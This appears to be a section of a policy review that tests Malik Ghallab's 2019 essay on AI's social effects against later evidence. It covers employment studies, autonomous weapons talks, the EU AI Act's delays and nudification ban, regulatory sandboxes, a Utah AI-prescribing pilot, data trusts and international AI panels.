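Ghallab draws a much broader conclusion, that AI contradicts the assumption that markets are neutral and should remain unregulated. Few economists assume this, and countries with free markets have long had cartel laws. The findings are a reason to extend those laws to collusion without an agreement.

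### Jobs

Ghallab writes that the available studies on employment, though insufficient, "converge toward a substantial reduction of jobs" in the short to medium term. His main source is Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), which estimates that 9% of jobs in 21 countries are at high risk. He adds that a further 20 to 25% face a medium risk, and that other studies are more alarming.

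In the best known of the alarming studies, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that machines could do 47% of American jobs within "a decade or two". They rated 702 whole occupations, so if a machine could do bookkeeping, they counted every bookkeeper's job as at risk. Arntz and colleagues looked instead at the tasks of individual workers. If a bookkeeper also advises clients and trains new staff, the job is hard to automate entirely, even if software takes over the accounts. A later OECD paper also assessed tasks and put 14% of jobs in 32 countries at high risk and another 32% at medium risk, according to an article reproduced on the blog beSpacific.

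Ghallab's claim was too strong even for 2019, because the estimates did not converge and did not measure a reduction in jobs. They covered what machines could technically do, but an employer may find automation too expensive or use the savings to hire people for other work. Arntz and colleagues wrote their paper partly to argue that the occupation-based figures exaggerated the threat.

Employment data from 2025 and 2026 show no mass layoffs. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an estimate by The Economist that AI had created roughly a million American jobs since mid-2023, against about 200,000 layoffs attributed to it. The survey and the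 layoff count are hard to reconcile, because 3% of American workers is about five million people. Either many workers blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, or the official attributions miss most of the layoffs AI caused.

Counting layoffs may miss jobs that employers never filled. The Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-research group, and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap arose because employers did not hire, and the researchers name AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021–22 could explain part of it. The 1.5 million figure also depends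 on the assumption that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued.

Comparing occupations shows AI's part in this more clearly. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of Americans. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations by how much people in them actually used AI. They found no effect on employment overall, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the heavily exposed occupations, and low earners were affected most. The two results are compatible, because employment can fall among young workers without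 a noticeable change in the average for all ages.

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ widely. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes scenarios from Anthropic in which losses on that scale could come within four years. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, expect that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, they estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Employers' own predictions of job cuts have so far been too high. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, while 14% in the next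 survey said it had.

Ghallab's remark about policy has held up better than his forecast. He wrote that unemployment benefits suit temporary fluctuations, not a long-lasting change. If AI affects employment mainly by reducing hiring, the problem is worse than he described, because graduates who cannot find work have usually not worked long enough to claim benefits.

### Autonomous weapons

Ghallab argues that AI cannot be contained the way nuclear weapons have been. AI is dual-use, meaning the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, and anyone can move it from one to the other. It is also cheaper than heavy weapons, so rogue groups can obtain it. He says that international agreements, including the Arms Trade Treaty, do not cover drones and robots, and he supports the open letter in which thousands of researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

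Ghallab was right about the cost, as the war in Ukraine shows. Both armies rely on drones built from commercial parts, and some of these drones can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the radio link. His claim about the treaty was partly wrong, because governments generally read its category of combat aircraft as including large armed drones, though small commercial drones and software fall outside it.

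Ghallab's argument about dual use proves less than it seems to, because a ban can apply to a weapon or its use without controlling the underlying technology. This is presumably the kind of ban he supports. Many of the chemicals used in weapons have ordinary industrial uses, but a treaty bans the weapons, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Landmines are cheap and easy to make, yet most countries have given them up. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, and inspectors can control the technology itself because enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce and hard to make.

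Checking compliance is a more serious difficulty. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and an army could convert one into the other with a software update. Countries may also leave a ban when they feel threatened. In 2025 five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Some roboticists, notably Ronald Arkin, oppose an outright ban because they think machines that feel neither fear nor anger might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Nobody has tested this in combat, and building such machines would require the kind of specification that Ghallab doubts anyone can write.

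Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Their latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold wider consultations in New York. Russia was one of the three opponents. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force.

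## What the record of institutions shows about the case for governance

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, informally at first, without agreeing on a binding rule. This is roughly what one would expect from Ghallab's argument. He thinks ethical commitments are too weak, law comes too late, and nobody can predict a technology's social effects, so societies should try technologies on a small scale before releasing them widely. He could cite little evidence for these claims in 2019, but laws, pilots and international bodies have since provided a fair amount.

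### Ethics commitments

Ghallab considers it natural for companies to harvest profitable data as long as this is legal. He sees regulation as the urgent need and cites in support the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who had argued that the remedy for a business model built on surveillance is public policy, not ethical outrage.

An experiment from the year before the essay supports the case for governance. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave workplace dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Some participants were told to consider the code of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, but they decided in much the same way as the rest. Reading a code once is a weak intervention, so the result is weak evidence about companies with serious internal checks.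 But a company can also drop a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Google made a voluntary pledge in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and removed it in February 2025.

Polyxeni Vassilakopoulou and colleagues warn in a 2022 journal editorial, *Responsible AI*, that the term can become a tool for "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to make a business look acceptable. They observe that big technology companies began promoting their guidelines after public criticism.

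Still, guidelines often become the basis for law. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025) traces the European Union's AI Act to ethics guidelines that a group of over 50 experts wrote, revised after public comment and published in 2019. Similarly, several of the largest AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when California required all of them, in 2025, to publish such frameworks and follow them.

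Ghallab doesn't discuss the downsides of regulation. He credits the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, with strengthening privacy, though he notes that some critics find it insufficient. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and colleagues (2022) estimate in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that the law drove about a third of the apps from Google's store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of those apps presumably made their money from personal data and deserved to go. The law clearly changed what companies did, which is Ghallab's point, but users also lost products they might have wanted.

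### How long regulation takes

The EU's AI Act is the obvious test of Ghallab's claim that regulation takes decades. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties, such as risk management, testing and human oversight, fall on high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education and policing. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but nine days before they did, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the EU published an amendment that postponed them. They now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts, about seven years after the Act was proposed.

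The official reason for the delay is that the necessary standards and support were not ready, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote. Standards describe how a company can show that its system is, for example, accurate enough. Writing them requires specifying what a system should do in an open world, and the difficulty of doing that also holds up verification. Politics also played a part. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the amendment through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The other, Michael McNamara, described the amendment as a way to give companies legal certainty while keeping the act's structure.

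Technology moved faster than lawmakers, as Ghallab expected. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations, which were still going on when ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

Other parts of the act took effect sooner. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, one of the practices that Ghallab said would continue until someone regulated it. Enforcement began in August 2026, along with a duty for chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes. The July amendment also lets companies process personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which should make it easier to do the fairness audits Ghallab wanted.

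Seven years is shorter than the decades Ghallab describes, but he starts counting when people begin to understand a problem, not when someone drafts a bill. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's, a London medical school, had used a computer program that marked down women and applicants with non-European names. The AI Act classes admissions software as high-risk, so by his count specific rules will have taken almost forty years. But the commission didn't need an AI law to act against St George's, because ordinary discrimination law already applied. Ghallab tends to write as if nothing constrains a technology until someone regulates it specifically.

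The ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, looks like a clear counterexample. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) attributes it to outrage that year over sexual images of people that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had made without their consent. The Commission had proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, before the outrage, and the European Parliament's notice on its members' own changes, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, presents the ban as new. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May, and Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. Providers may no longer sell systems that make such images, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have adequate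 safeguards against it.

The EU went from scandal to ban in less than a year, partly because a suitable bill was already in progress and hardly anyone defends these apps. But an app called DeepNude had done the same thing in June 2019, some ten weeks before Ghallab's essay appeared. Legislators wrote the ban within months, but they didn't try until more than six years after DeepNude, following a scandal involving a famous company. Ghallab exaggerates how long regulation must take, but he seems right that most of the time goes into building the political will.

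### Precaution and public debate

In his October 2019 interview with CNRS Le Journal, Ghallab added to the essay's proposals by calling citizen debates essential and saying that governments should not hesitate to apply the precautionary principle when necessary, as they already do for other technologies. This principle allows authorities to restrict something that threatens serious harm before science has proved the danger. France wrote it into its constitution in 2005 for environmental damage.

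The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, forbids every option, because inaction carries risks too. For example, if Waymo's driverless cars injure about 80% fewer people than human drivers do, a government that keeps them off the road as a precaution accepts injuries it could have prevented. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, goes further and argues for "permissionless innovation", where companies may try anything by default and the law deals with harms as they appear. Ghallab's qualifier "when necessary" avoids Sunstein's objection, but he doesn't say what would make precaution necessary.

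That same month in France, a convention of 150 people chosen by lot began meeting to debate climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered, but he later dropped or weakened many of them. A government can learn from such a debate what informed citizens want, but it remains free to ignore them.

### Experiments before deployment

A social experiment is an option between a ban and a full release. Ghallab reasons that if societies learn about a technology's effects before they adopt it, the law has less catching up to do. He also expects simulation to help, though he admits it is only beginning in the social sciences.

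Regulatory sandboxes come close to the idea. In a sandbox, a company tries a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the AI Act as passed in 2024 required every member state to set one up for AI within two years.

Sandboxes mostly address narrower questions than Ghallab's. Norway's welfare agency brought a program for predicting the length of sick leave to a sandbox run by the country's data protection authority. The main finding was that the agency lacked a clear legal basis for training the program on past claimants' records. This was useful to know in advance, but it isn't a social effect. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues evaluated the British sandbox in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020) and found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering,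 which doesn't show whether their customers were better off.

The AI Act also lets companies test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox for up to six months, or twelve with an extension. The people involved must normally give informed consent. Ghallab doesn't discuss consent, which is easy to get from a patient but practically impossible to get from pedestrians in a robotaxi trial. A trial of this length also can't reveal much about the effects on future generations, whose interests are part of his test of social acceptability.

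Utah's pilot of AI prescribing, which began on 5 October 2026, fits Ghallab's proposal better. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that can prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

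This should catch common mistakes quickly, but it is worse at catching rare ones. Suppose the AI's prescriptions seriously harm one patient in 1,000. The chance of at least one case among the first 500 patients is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, so the close review would probably end without one. It would take about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing a case. That limitation is probably acceptable for a mild condition and a short list of creams, but it would not be for heart drugs.

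### Effects that appear only at scale

The main objection to social experiments is that some effects appear only at large scale, so even a carefully monitored small trial would miss them. If an AI prescribed antibiotics, for example, each prescription might be right for the patient while millions together bred resistant bacteria. A reviewer who checked prescriptions one at a time would find nothing wrong. The effects that worry Ghallab most, on employment, democracy and social cohesion, are largely of this kind.

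A better design can deal with part of the problem. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo, Marc Gurgand and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a French programme that helped young graduates find work. An ordinary trial would compare people who got help with people who did not. The researchers also varied the share of job seekers offered help across 235 local areas, from none to all. They found that some of those who got jobs had displaced others who received no help, so a simple comparison would have made the programme look better than it was. A government could introduce an AI system in the same way, varying how widely it is used from town to town.

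The other reply is staged deployment, in which the authorities let a technology grow step by step, measure its effects at each step, and keep the power to stop it. California did this with robotaxis. In August 2023 it allowed Cruise to expand its paid service in San Francisco. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck, and the state suspended the company's permit. Stopping a technology is harder when the damage builds slowly or when people have come to depend on it.

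Ghallab turns to experiments because law is slow, but he does not address the more basic problem that a company has little reason to accept a slow release unless some law prevents a fast one. Utah could set Nolla's terms because prescribing medicine requires a licence, and California could stop Cruise because robotaxis need a permit. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to release ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million users within about two months. His proposal therefore works best where licensing already exists, because elsewhere it needs new laws, and it was meant to make up for how slowly those are made.

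Without a licensing law, researchers can usually study a product only after its release. The recent experiments on AI persuasion are roughly the joint work of AI and social science that Ghallab asked for, but they began when hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots.

### Data trusts

Ghallab took the idea of data trusts from Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, who proposed in 2019 that people pool their rights over their data and appoint trustees with a legal duty to act for them. Delacroix and Lawrence later helped start an initiative that funded three British pilots, which covered a coastal town, a study of Scottish births, and patient records held by family doctors. None of the pilots was designed to bargain with a large platform. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs proposed a trust for the data from a district full of sensors, then abandoned the whole project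 in 2020.

The EU has given such bodies a legal framework. Since September 2023, businesses that act as intermediaries for data have had to register, and they may not use the data for their own purposes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make registration voluntary.

The most likely reason for the slow progress is that a trust has little to bargain with. A platform can refuse to negotiate and still infer much about the trust's members from other people's data. Copyright holders are in a stronger position because they can sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books. Ghallab was right that collective bargaining could correct the imbalance between users and platforms, but users would first need a comparable legal claim over the models built from their data.

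### The Paris forum and the international panels

When Ghallab wrote the essay, the G7 had announced plans for an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science. He helped prepare for the panel by organising the Global Forum on AI for Humanity with Bertrand Braunschweig of Inria. Macron had announced the forum a year before it was held in Paris on 28–30 October 2019. Ghallab told an interviewer to expect about 450 participants from 24 countries, most of them academics, and about 150 speakers. He called the forum a launch pad and hoped that its recommendations would become the panel's first agenda. Braunschweig and Ghallab followed the forum with a book, *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021).

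The new body, the Global Partnership on AI, started in June 2020 with 15 members, including the EU. As Ghallab had expected, it relied on the OECD for its secretariat and worked through expert groups. One group covered responsible AI, and another covered data governance and commissioned research on data trusts. But the partnership mostly ran its own projects and did not assess the state of the science as the IPCC does, and China never joined. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI.

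Two later efforts are closer to the original plan. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first appeared in full in January 2025. It reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel's remit excludes military AI, including the autonomous weapons that Ghallab wanted to ban.

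An IPCC for AI thus took about seven years to go from announcement to appointed members, and it can only advise. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go further, and has asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026). With climate change, governments founded the IPCC in 1988 and signed a treaty only four years later, but global emissions are much higher today than they were then.

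### How other researchers have used the essay

Ghallab took part in the Paris forum, but there is no evidence that his essay influenced the forum, the later panels or the AI Act. Its visible influence is on other papers and seems modest. Vassilakopoulou and colleagues do not cite it, though they agree with him that humans remain responsible for AI and that nobody should treat machines as moral agents. They take their definition of responsible AI from Virginia Dignum's book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2019.

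Gadekallu and colleagues cite Ghallab once, for the point that the market gives too little incentive to develop socially beneficial AI. But much of their chapter on challenges follows his essay in order, from incentives and integrative research through safety-critical systems and privacy to social risks, often in similar words and with many of the same references.

The survey also changes an important part of Ghallab's argument. He writes that societies need decades to build the social forces "required to impose regulations". In the survey, those forces are needed "to frame a standard ethical guidelines", and social experiments are meant to close the gap between technology and guidelines. The survey does call for more regulation elsewhere, but most of its practical advice is for companies, such as hiring diverse teams and monitoring models for errors. A reader who knew the essay only through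 the survey could miss that Ghallab considers guidelines insufficient.

No one seems to have published a reply to the essay, perhaps because researchers who worried about AI in 2019 already agreed with much of it. Social experiments are the most distinctive part of Ghallab's case and the easiest to attack, but apparently no one has criticized them in response to him.
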